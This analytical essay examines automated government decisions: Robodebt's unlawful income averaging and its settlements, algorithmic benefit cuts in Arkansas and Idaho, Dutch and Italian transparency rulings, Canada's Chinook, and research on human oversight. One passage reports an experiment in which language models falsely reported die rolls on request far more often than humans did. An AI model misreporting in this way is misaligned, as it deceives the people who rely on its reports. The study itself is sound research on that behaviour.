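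Officials had matched tax and benefit data for years before Robodebt, but they used a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand and asked employers for details. Robodebt treated a mismatch as close to proof, and its planners intended to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years.

### The Amato orders

Deanna Amato, a government worker in Melbourne, had a Robodebt of $2,754. The New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019) reports that after she sued, officials recalculated the debt using better information and found she owed $1.48. The government had already taken her tax refund.

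On 27 November 2019 the government conceded the main points and Justice Davies made orders by consent. The Act creates a debt only when someone has received a benefit they were not entitled to. Nobody had evidence of what Amato earned in particular fortnights, only a year's income divided by 26. The conclusion that she owed the debt was therefore "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", as Information Age quotes the court. According to Victoria Legal Aid, which brought the case, the government also conceded that it had acted unlawfully in adding the 10% penalty and seizing the refund, and paid her $92 in interest.

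These orders covered only Amato. In June 2021, Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia made declarations for hundreds of thousands of others in a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Under these declarations, a debt was invalid if officials had relied solely on averaged tax data and had no other evidence that the person earned a steady income. They did not ban averaging altogether. An average might be good evidence of income for a clerk on a fixed salary, but it is almost useless for a cook who worked for half the year.

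The Act told officials how to calculate income, and the rule in the software used a different calculation. This legal error did not depend on automation. In 2015 staff ran a manual version of the scheme that also relied on employers' figures when people did not reply, and any debt they based on averaging alone would have had the same defect. In the Targeted Compliance Framework, by contrast, the problem was a missing discretion.

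### What officials knew

The government received warnings about averaging from the start. The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, traced the main legal advice:

- In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A policy adviser made the same point and added that the debts might be wrong.
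- In early 2017, after a wave of bad publicity, another in-house lawyer at the department advised that officials could use averaging "as a last resort". The lawyer cited no legislation or case law for this.
- In August 2018, the outside law firm Clayton Utz produced a draft advice that averaging was not permissible. Nobody had it finalised or acted on it.
- In March 2019, government lawyers gave similar advice about a claim by another recipient, Madeleine Masterton. Officials reduced her debt to nil in the hope of ending the case.
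- In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaged data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings.

In February 2015 the Department of Human Services, which administered benefits and had devised the scheme, correctly told the Social Services minister, Scott Morrison, that the scheme would need new legislation. Within weeks, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It included an assurance that officials would assess income as before, and stated that no legislation was necessary. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The Royal Commission found the assurance false, and did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought averaging had been dropped.

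By 30 May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, had also ruled against averaging in about 29 cases, according to Murphy. The government could have appealed and obtained a binding ruling. Instead, officials corrected the individual debts and kept using the method. They could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so successful claimants could not easily find out about each other.

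When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, officials first gave him the favourable advice. After he pressed them, they produced the 2014 advice and told him that a later change to the scheme had dealt with the concerns raised in it. The supposed change, which let people correct the tax data, had been part of the plan from the start. His April 2017 report concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the legislation, and ministers cited it for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

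This fits Rubel and colleagues' definition of laundering quite well, though the people misled included Cabinet as well as benefit recipients. Recipients saw a figure from the tax office, which looked neutral and was often correct for the year. The contestable choice was to divide that figure evenly, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation. News stories at the end of 2016 exposed the incorrect debts, but much of the evidence about what officials knew emerged only when the Royal Commission used its powers to demand documents, of which the government provided more than 958,000.

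### Money and responsibility

The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to refund what it had recovered and cancel the unpaid debts. Murphy then approved a $112 million settlement, meant roughly to compensate people for the time they had gone without their money. He saw little in the evidence before him to show that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he preferred to explain it as a massive "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy.

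The Royal Commission's documents weakened that explanation. Two members of the class action sought to appeal, alleging misfeasance in public office. An official commits this tort by knowingly or recklessly exceeding their powers, while knowing that this will probably harm someone or being recklessly indifferent to that risk. The parties settled again, and Justice Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), he wrote that the case for misfeasance was stronger from 2017 onwards, but he did not have to decide it because the parties had settled.

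The new settlement provides another $475 million in compensation. People from whom the government recovered money on an averaged debt can generally take a fixed $1,750. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get $1,000 if they show the debt caused them loss. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, with a limit of $50,000 for psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), which puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The original budget package, of which Robodebt was the largest part, was meant to save $1.7 billion over five years.

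The lawyers running the settlement expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

Few individuals have faced formal findings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. It made the same finding about Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It referred neither of them to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to the investigation are inadmissible in criminal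 proceedings.

The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, who had since served as prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. Morrison (2026) says in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the NACC rejected this finding too. Corruption requires more than failing to ask an obvious question, so clearing him of corruption does not by itself settle whether he should have asked it.

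### Making the same rule again

If a court strikes down a rule because the agency adopted it improperly, the same rule may return once the agency follows the correct procedure. The Arkansas department tried to bring back its tier method on 18 May 2018, four days after Griffen's ruling, by filing it as an emergency rule, which did not need the usual public notice. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt for defying his order.

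The state supreme court overturned the contempt finding in April 2019. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department appeared to have evaded Griffen's order "by running to the legislature" for its emergency rule, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports. He pointed out that the department had not shown it had asked federal officials whether it could allocate hours another way.

Meanwhile, the department had adopted a new rule by the ordinary procedure. Griffen's court accepted that the procedure had been followed properly and lifted the injunction. On 11 April 2019 the supreme court dismissed the department's remaining appeal because there was no longer a live dispute, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The plaintiffs had kept the algorithm from cutting their hours for a time and had won the public a chance to comment, but they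 had no new right to a nurse's judgement or to any particular number of hours.

The British government had similar options after *Lumba*. The justices agreed unanimously that the Home Secretary could have a policy on when she would normally detain people, as the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011) explains. She could therefore publish a much stricter policy than the old one, as long as officials still considered each case. Publishing the near-total ban itself would probably not have been enough, because it would still have fettered her discretion.

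Robodebt was harder to repair because notice and consultation could not have changed what the Act required. But a legislature can amend an Act, sometimes retrospectively, as the British Parliament did when it let computers issue tax penalties. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on the point, partly so that officials would address the question earlier. It also recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

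To make averaging lawful in 2015, ministers would have had to ask Parliament to retrospectively change the basis on which people had already received and spent their benefits. The Royal Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition in Parliament and from the public. That is probably a large part of why the proposal for Cabinet left averaging out.

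## The duty to give reasons and disclose the record

The Robodebt notices gave people a figure without explaining the calculation behind it. Where a duty to give reasons applies, an omission like that can be a legal error in itself. The public body has to state the basis of its decision, and a court can compare that basis with the material officials had. If the two do not match, the court will normally set the decision aside, even if officials could have justified the same result on other grounds.

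The duty helps counter decision laundering because anyone who hides the real reason for a decision usually has to give another reason, which a court may be able to test.

### The American test

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US securities regulator had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The regulator relied on rules it thought judges had already laid down for people in the managers' position, but the Supreme Court found that judges had not done so. The regulator's lawyers also defended the order by citing its experience of the industry, but the Court refused to uphold the order on a ground the regulator had not relied on when making it. The regulator then made the same order again, this time citing its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

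*State Farm* (1983) concerned whether an agency's reason fit the evidence. The federal road safety agency had scrapped a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It argued that carmakers would install belts that people could detach. That was a reason to doubt the belts, but the agency had not explained why it was dropping airbags too. The Court sent the decision back and refused to let the agency's lawyers supply the missing explanation during the case.

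Both rulings bar post hoc rationalisation, meaning a justification produced after a decision that was not the actual basis for it. They are less effective against an official who invents a reason and records it by the time the decision is made.

### A contrived reason

The US Supreme Court case *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision in March 2018 to ask about citizenship on the 2020 census. Ross said the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau had advised against the question, predicting that response rates among noncitizen households would fall by 5.1%.

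The majority thought Ross had weighed the evidence and explained his choice well enough to pass the ordinary test. But internal documents showed that he had started working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question and thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". Commerce staff tried to get a request for it from the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office before they approached the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers, who showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff then contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter requesting the question. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined.

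The Court held, by five votes to four, that the voting rights explanation "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. It did not hold that the question itself was unlawful. Ross could have tried again with a better explanation, but the forms had to go to the printers, and the government dropped the question in July 2019.

This is close to a legal rule against laundering, although no software was involved. Ross got another department to ask for what he already wanted, then presented his decision as a response to the request.

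The rule is narrow, though. The US Supreme Court called the circumstances unusual, and it accepted that officials often have political reasons they do not state, which do not invalidate a decision that also rests on the stated reason. Suppose the housing director had written in March that she was lowering the threshold to help tenants who were likely to stay out of arrears. If she partly believed it, an American court would probably accept the explanation, even if saving money mattered more to her. Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought that a record would almost never prove that a stated reason had played no part. He also feared that the ruling would encourage opponents of any controversial policy to allege bad faith.

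### Reasons in English law

English law has no general duty to give reasons, but fairness sometimes requires them, and the leading case on when it does is *Doody* (1993). The Home Secretary decided how long people serving mandatory life sentences had to stay in prison before being considered for release. Judges advised him, but prisoners did not see the advice and got no explanation if he chose a longer period. The House of Lords held that prisoners were entitled to the substance of the judges' advice and to the Home Secretary's reasons for departing from it. Without these, a prisoner had almost no way of telling whether the decision contained an error that a court could correct. The Home Secretary therefore had to show "how his mind is working", in the phrase Sales quotes.

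A public body that had to give reasons when it made its decision cannot ordinarily expand or change them later, particularly if no record from the time supports the new version. Courts are more flexible if the body gave no reasons. They have considered explanations in later letters, and have sometimes refused a remedy because adequate reasons had arrived before the hearing.

Sales thinks courts should in principle be more willing to accept later reasons for automated decisions, since giving reasons immediately would often slow a system down. He adds that judges should be careful, especially where the official responsible for the system cannot explain the result. Even with that caveat, his view seems too generous, because people construct rationalisations in the time between a decision and its explanation. Sales also notes that systems can be designed to leave a good audit trail, and a public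 body that chose not to do this has a poor excuse for giving its reasons late.

### Questioning officials and rerunning software

In the census case, the plaintiffs obtained more than 12,000 pages of internal material after the government's first administrative record turned out to be incomplete. American courts normally look only at the record and rarely let anyone question officials about what they were thinking. The classic authority is *United States v. Morgan* (1941). The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum fees for agents at the Kansas City stockyards, and a lower court let the agents' lawyers question him at length about how he had studied the evidence and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court disapproved, reasoning that nobody may cross-examine a judge about how they reached a judgment and that officials deserve similar respect.

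A later case, *Overton Park* (1971), allows an exception on a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. The depositions in the humanities grants case were therefore unusual.

The reasons behind *Morgan*, that testifying takes officials away from their work and that the prospect of questioning makes them less frank with colleagues, mostly do not apply to software. Software can also be tested in ways that an official cannot. If the city had kept the old versions of its tool, an expert could run a refused tenant's application through February's version and then March's, and find that only the threshold had changed. The expert could also alter one fact at a time to find out what would have earned her a grant. These tests would not work on an official, who would remember their earlier answers and know about the lawsuit.

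But this would show only how the threshold affected the tenant, not why the director moved it. To learn why, a claimant needs the director's emails or testimony, and the usual limits apply again. Rerunning a system is also possible only if someone kept the old version and the inputs, and the claimant can get access to them.

### Idaho's secret formula

The plaintiffs in *K.W. v. Armstrong* had to fight for that access. Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for the care of adults with developmental disabilities who live outside institutions. Each year an assessor records a person's needs on a form, and software turns the answers into a budget by adjusting a fixed sum. For one participant in 2011–12, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made further adjustments. Each amount looks like a measurement on a printout but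 reflects somebody's choice about method or data.

In 2011 the state cut many of these budgets, by as much as 42% according to the complaint quoted by Courthouse News. When people asked why, officials said the reasons were "trade secrets", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, represented the participants in the lawsuit, which began in January 2012.

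In the Idaho case, the duty to give reasons came from the US Constitution, which forbids a state to take property without due process. Courts treat benefits that a person already qualifies for as property, so the state must explain a cut in enough detail for the person to prepare a response. Idaho argued that calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). The federal appeals court disagreed and kept in place an injunction that had stopped the cuts and required the state to hand over specified documents behind the calculations.

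The plaintiffs could now examine how the state had built its formula. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes what they found:

- The state started with 3,512 participant records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong.
- Another 643 had identification numbers that matched nobody in the state's systems, and one record gave a person's budget as $24 million.
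- The software finally used 733 records, about a fifth of the original number. (The judge put the unused share at 66%, apparently counting from the records that survived the first cull.)
- State employees estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to 10% or 15% of participants.
- When staff used to reconsider budgets by hand, they increased 62% of them. The state had since abolished this review.

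The state knew it needed to recalculate the formula every year but had not done so. A manager testified that officials had always meant to test the tool regularly but had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit.

Judge Lynn Winmill ruled in March 2016 that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their property arbitrarily. He also criticised the appeals process, in which reviewers could increase a budget only if the person needed it for "health and safety", a phrase nobody had defined, and gave no reasons when they refused. Participants could not use their own assessment booklets as evidence at a hearing because the publisher wanted to protect its copyright. Winmill thought the state could protect the publisher in other ways, such as releasing only the relevant pages under a court order.

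The plaintiffs first won because the state's notices did not explain the cuts. Once the formula was disclosed, they could also challenge it by showing that it was bad. The judge in Arkansas never ruled on whether the formula was sound.

The state agreed to let the public inspect its budget methods and to build a new system. It then chose an assessment tool owned by a professional association, which refused to let participants see the user's manual under any circumstances and moved to end the contract for using the tool. The manual explains how assessors should score each answer, so without it a participant could hardly show that an assessor had made a mistake. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale wrote in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023) that the tool would remain "a black box" for participants without the manual, and refused to let the state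 withhold it. The association was selling the manual on its website at the time.

The ruling survived another challenge in 2024, and the court then appointed a special master, an independent person who helps carry out a settlement. The state had promised a new budget system by 2020, but according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), the state was still selecting an assessment tool in September 2025. The lawsuit stopped the cuts, but more than 13 years later participants still had no new formula.

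### Nitrogen in the Netherlands

Idaho disclosed its formula because people sued. The Dutch Council of State, the country's highest court for most disputes with the government, required ministers to publish how a model worked without waiting for a request (Raad van State, 2017).

Nitrogen from farms and traffic settles on nature reserves and damages plants that need poor soil. The government predicted that the amount would fall, and created a programme that gave new projects an allowance equal to part of the expected reduction. Officials had to calculate each project's nitrogen with software called AERIUS. A project that would add more than 1 mole of nitrogen per hectare per year to a sensitive reserve needed a permit, which officials could grant if enough of the allowance remained. An environmental group challenged permits for six farms near two protected peatlands.

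The court saw the advantages of partly automated permits, but worried that an objector could not check a decision that came out of a "black box" and so would be at a disadvantage in court. It held that ministers must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the programme and its software. They must do this fully, in good time and on their own initiative, so that outsiders can assess them, or get an expert to do so, and a judge can review the result.

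The court then applied this standard to the model's assumptions. Existing policies accounted for about four-fifths of the predicted fall in nitrogen. But while calculated emissions of ammonia, a major source of nitrogen, had dropped by nearly 70% since 1990, the concentration measured in the air had not fallen since 2000. Officials said they had allowed for this, but nothing they had published showed how. They had also assumed economic growth of 2.5% a year, which they called a safety margin because growth would probably be lower. Nobody could tell how big the margin was, since the programme did not state how much growth they expected. The court found the explanation inadequate on both points and gave ministers a chance to improve it.

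This goes further than *Lumba*, which requires the government to publish what a person needs to argue their own case. The Dutch ruling covered assumptions that officials had made long before any farmer applied for a permit, and the people who benefited were third parties. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, complained that legal journals had overlooked this part of the ruling. In 2019 the same court stopped officials from using the programme to grant permits at all, but on nature protection grounds, because the government could not rely on future improvements that were still uncertain.

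### Italian teachers

Italy's Council of State took a similar position in 2019, in cases about an algorithm the education ministry had used to assign teachers to schools. Some teachers complained that it had sent them to distant provinces despite vacancies in places they had requested.

In April the court accepted that automation made sense for such a large and standardised task. But it held that the algorithm was a legal rule in mathematical form, so the ministry had to make it fully knowable, including who had written it, how it set priorities and which data it used. The procedure was unlawful because nobody could understand how the algorithm had distributed the posts. The teachers did not have to find the particular error that had sent them across the country, which would have been very hard without that explanation.

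Rulings in December added that an algorithm must not discriminate and must not be the only basis for a decision, so a person has to be able to check and reject its result. The court was also blunter about trade secrets than the judges in Idaho had been, saying that a company that supplies software for exercising public power has to accept the transparency that comes with it.

### Template refusals in Canada

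In Canada, the question is whether officials can satisfy the duty to give reasons by choosing them from a list. According to Otchengco, the immigration department has used Chinook, a tool built on Microsoft Excel, to process applications for temporary visas and permits since 2018. One module displays applicants' details in columns, and another gives officers ready-made reasons for refusal, which they can adapt to the applicant. In the *Ocran* case, the government defended Chinook as a way to handle very high numbers of applications, according to Best Lawyers' *In "Chinook" immigration system, profiling is encouraged*.

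Canadian courts ask whether a decision is justified, transparent and intelligible, a standard the Supreme Court set in *Vavilov* (2019). Judges accept short and even stock wording from busy visa officers if they can connect it to the file, but they enforce the bar on reasons given after the decision. In one case reported by Canadian Lawyer (*Federal Court remits case, as reasons of immigration minister's counsel can't replace...*), the judge refused to let government lawyers supply reasons that the visa officer had not given, and also refused to write better ones.

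Legal challenges to the use of Chinook have mostly failed. Mondaq's *Aye Aye to AI* describes *Haghshenas* (2023), in which a would-be entrepreneur argued that the software was unreliable and unfair to use. The court rejected this because an officer had made the decision. In another case, the Federal Court of Canada reasoned that using Chinook was not in itself unfair, because failing to consider someone's evidence makes a decision unreasonable whether or not the officer used software.

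The applicants in *Mehrara* (2024) did better, but learned little about Chinook. They told the Federal Court of Canada that the government had not kept some of the information the tool produced, so the judge could not see everything the officer had seen. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* explains that Justice Battista did not think this kind of case was the place to learn more about the tool. He still set the refusal aside because the officer's reasons did not deal adequately with the applicant's submissions, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*.

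Judges sensibly concentrate on the reasons. If an officer ignored a student's study plan, the student should win whatever software the officer used. But the student wins only a fresh decision, possibly from another officer using the same list of reasons, and the court does not have to find out whether the list encourages refusals. Finding out would require comparing many files and examining information that the applicants say nobody kept.

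*Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada* (2025), a paper by practising lawyers, describes a surge in refusals with boilerplate wording and little rational connection to the evidence. Immigration lawyers mainly see refused applicants, so their impressions may be too bleak, but the paper also draws on court statistics. If it is right, the threat of losing in court has not made officers write better reasons. Most refused visitors and students will not sue, and a template saves officers time on every file.

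### Where nobody owes a reason

A duty to give reasons usually applies to the final decision, but an automated tool may affect a case earlier. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used an algorithm to choose which benefit claims to investigate. A person it selects may face months of questions, but officials do not normally have to explain why they started an investigation. The Home Office's former tool for grading visa applications raised a related problem. According to Sales, the grade influenced the outcome, but an officer could write a refusal letter that gave accurate reasons about the applicant's finances without mentioning the grade.

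Even a claimant with a right to reasons may not be able to afford to test them. By 2016 the court had awarded the Idaho plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 in fees, partly for working out how the budget tool operated. The plaintiffs had a class action, the support of a national organisation and an order for documents. A refused tenant in England who relies on the city's candour is unlikely to find an expert to study a scoring tool within three months.

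English courts may also be less receptive to statistical evidence like that in the Idaho case, where Winmill relied on estimates that the tool failed 10% to 15% of people. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court warned judges against deciding whether a policy creates an unacceptable statistical risk of unfairness. It said they should ask instead whether officials can operate the policy lawfully, or whether its requirements will inevitably lead to unlawful treatment in an identifiable set of cases. A formula that is often wrong for reasons nobody can predict might pass that test.

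### Adapting the duty

Sales thinks existing law is adequate if judges change some of their practices. For commercially sensitive code, they could use confidentiality rings, which let only named people see a document. They could admit more expert evidence and let lawyers cross-examine the experts. If there are signs of a systemic problem, a court could make the public body explain how the system works and what results it produces, beyond the individual case. Courts already expect a party to prove facts that only it knows, and may draw conclusions against a party that fails to call an obvious witness.

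The last proposal is the most promising, because it does not require the claimant to understand the system first. Confidentiality rings help with trade secrets, but they can mean that a claimant's lawyers know why she lost and cannot tell her. They also do little for the next person who is refused because of the same code. The Dutch and Italian approach is better here because it makes the explanation public, although a supplier may then withdraw its product, as happened in Idaho.

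None of these changes would create a duty to give reasons where none exists, and judges would still need some sign that something was wrong. In the rent fund, a housing charity could point out that refusals doubled in March. If the court then required the city to explain the increase, an honest city would say that the director lowered the threshold to save money. The city might instead say that more high-risk tenants had applied. Rerunning March's applications with February's threshold would show whether that explained the increase.

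## When human sign-off counts as a decision

If a court asks the city why refusals doubled, the city might answer that an officer approved every one. Human sign-off means that a person approves an automated system's output before it takes effect. Whether that counts as a decision depends on what the person actually does. Some of the research on how people behave when a machine comes between them and an outcome concerns the person who sets up the machine, so the research is relevant to the housing director as well as her officers.

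### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people cheat more when a machine acts for them. Participants all saw the same ten die rolls and earned one US cent for every point reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to report them, in one of three ways.

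| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Entered each roll | 95% |
| Program following rules | Chose a number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Program learning from examples | Picked one of three sets of sample reports | About 50% |
| Program pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

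In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were much the same.

The researchers argue that vague instructions make cheating more comfortable. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to spell out a lie, as they would by writing the rule "if I roll a 1, report a 6". This explanation is plausible, but the design may exaggerate the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who set it at random would have been classed as dishonest six times out of seven. The results held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories, but random settings would have inflated those numbers too.

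The housing director lowered a threshold, which is much like writing a rule, and the change log records exactly what she did. If the tool had accepted goals, she could have told it to give more weight to protecting the fund, and truthfully said that she never told it to refuse anyone.

Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, for a human agent and for a language model. In the die-roll task, participants did not ask for significantly more cheating from the models than from people. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, they asked for slightly more from the models.

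The AI agents complied with requests to cheat more often than the human agents did. When instructed to cheat fully on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests, although they lost money by refusing. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, reduced the models' compliance the most. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

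Human subordinates can make it harder to launder a decision because they sometimes refuse or tell outsiders what is happening, as some NEH employees did when DOGE cancelled the humanities grants. An official who replaces them with software removes that check, though the software may leave better records.

### Whether delegating reduces blame

Officials might also delegate because they expect to be blamed less. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested this on 149 people at a German university. Each participant attempted ten visual puzzles and then chose whether to rely on their own answers or a delegate's. For one group the delegate was another participant, and for the other an algorithm programmed to make about as many mistakes as the people in the room. A third person, who was paid only if a randomly chosen answer was right, could then raise or cut the decision-maker's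 pay by up to €4.

When an answer was wrong, people who could delegate to a human received an average of €0.83 if they had delegated, about the same as the €0.73 they received if they had relied on themselves. People who could delegate to the algorithm received an average of €1.30 if they had delegated and €0.85 if they had relied on themselves. When the answer was right, delegating made no significant difference to the amount received in either group.

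This is fairly weak evidence that machines deflect blame. The algorithm result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.041), and Feier and colleagues tested each group separately without reporting whether the two gaps differed. The average payment was positive even after a failure, so the lighter "punishment" was a larger reward. The shares of participants who delegated to the algorithm (56%) and to a human (46%) did not differ significantly, so participants did not seem to expect this leniency.

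Surveys give mixed results on whether people blame government less when an algorithm is involved in a decision. Tao, Wan and Wen (2024), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, presented 1,098 Chinese citizens with administrative errors and found that they blamed the authorities less if AI had made the decision or helped with it. But Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands and found that they held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. The Dutch respondents held a public body more responsible if it had built the algorithm itself than if an outside developer had, which gives officials some reason to buy tools rather than build them, as the housing director did.

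A third experiment, *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025), found that people considered selfish decision-makers more responsible if they had followed AI advice than if they had followed human advice, but punished both groups equally.

The two surveys were done in different countries and described different kinds of wrong, so it is hard to say why they disagree. Both also told respondents what went wrong and who or what caused it. But the rent fund's tenants don't know that the director moved the threshold, so she can escape blame even if the public would judge her as harshly as anyone else.

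### How reviewers use a recommendation

A reviewer shows automation bias by accepting a system's output uncritically despite evidence against it, and selective adherence by following the output mainly when it fits their existing beliefs. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for both.

Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The instructions said the score was 95% accurate and came from either an algorithm or human consultants. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe.

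| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most people in every group overrode the score, and nobody seemed unduly impressed by the algorithm. The civil servants trusted it significantly less than they trusted the consultants.

In the second experiment, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, for some participants and a typical Dutch name for others. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score and dismissed her when she had the Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6% when she had the Dutch name. This suggests selective adherence, but the result was significant only on a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. The bias was no worse when the score came from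 an algorithm than when it came from consultants.

The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That seems likely, though the experiment cannot show how long the effect lasted.

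The task was also easy for reviewers, because they had only three teachers to consider and the evidence against the score was in the same small table as the score. Automation bias here meant trusting an algorithm more than a human expert, so the experiments could not detect a tendency to trust both too much.

Other studies have found more deference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. This fits what happened at ICE, where officers had to justify departing from recommendations and almost never overrode a recommendation to detain.

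Expertise and motivation seem to make people less likely to follow wrong automated advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy items, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 60% lower, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field. Many of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers.

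A public body has a good deal of control over how carefully its staff review, because it decides who reviews, how much time they have and whether disagreeing takes more work than agreeing.

### Green's case against human oversight

Green (2021) is more pessimistic in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that prescribe such oversight. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, others stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches rely on people to oversee algorithms, which people do badly.

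He accepts that people sometimes override algorithms, but finds that they often do so in the wrong cases. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Training does not reliably prevent automation bias, and explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

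Green also argues that human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. An agency can answer objections to a faulty tool by promising that a person will check its output, and if the check fails, that person gets the blame. In the rent fund, the officers who signed the refusals would have to answer for a threshold they did not choose. Sign-off can therefore help to launder a decision by making the director's single choice look like thousands of individual judgements by her staff.

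The research on expert reviewers is one reply to Green. If much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to try, it may apply less to trained officials working on their own cases. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff caught many of a child welfare tool's errors. But ICE's officers were also doing their own jobs, so experience alone is not enough to prevent automation bias.

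Another reply is that human review has purposes besides accuracy. Sales argues that people should remain involved as "safety-valves" who can produce a fair result in unusual cases, and he thinks there is value in being heard by another human being. This matters in the rent fund because the tool predicts future arrears, while the statutory test is hardship. An officer who pays a tenant with a score of 80 may be deciding well under the statute even if the nonpayment risk is misjudged. Studies that count such departures from the score as errors would overlook this possibility.

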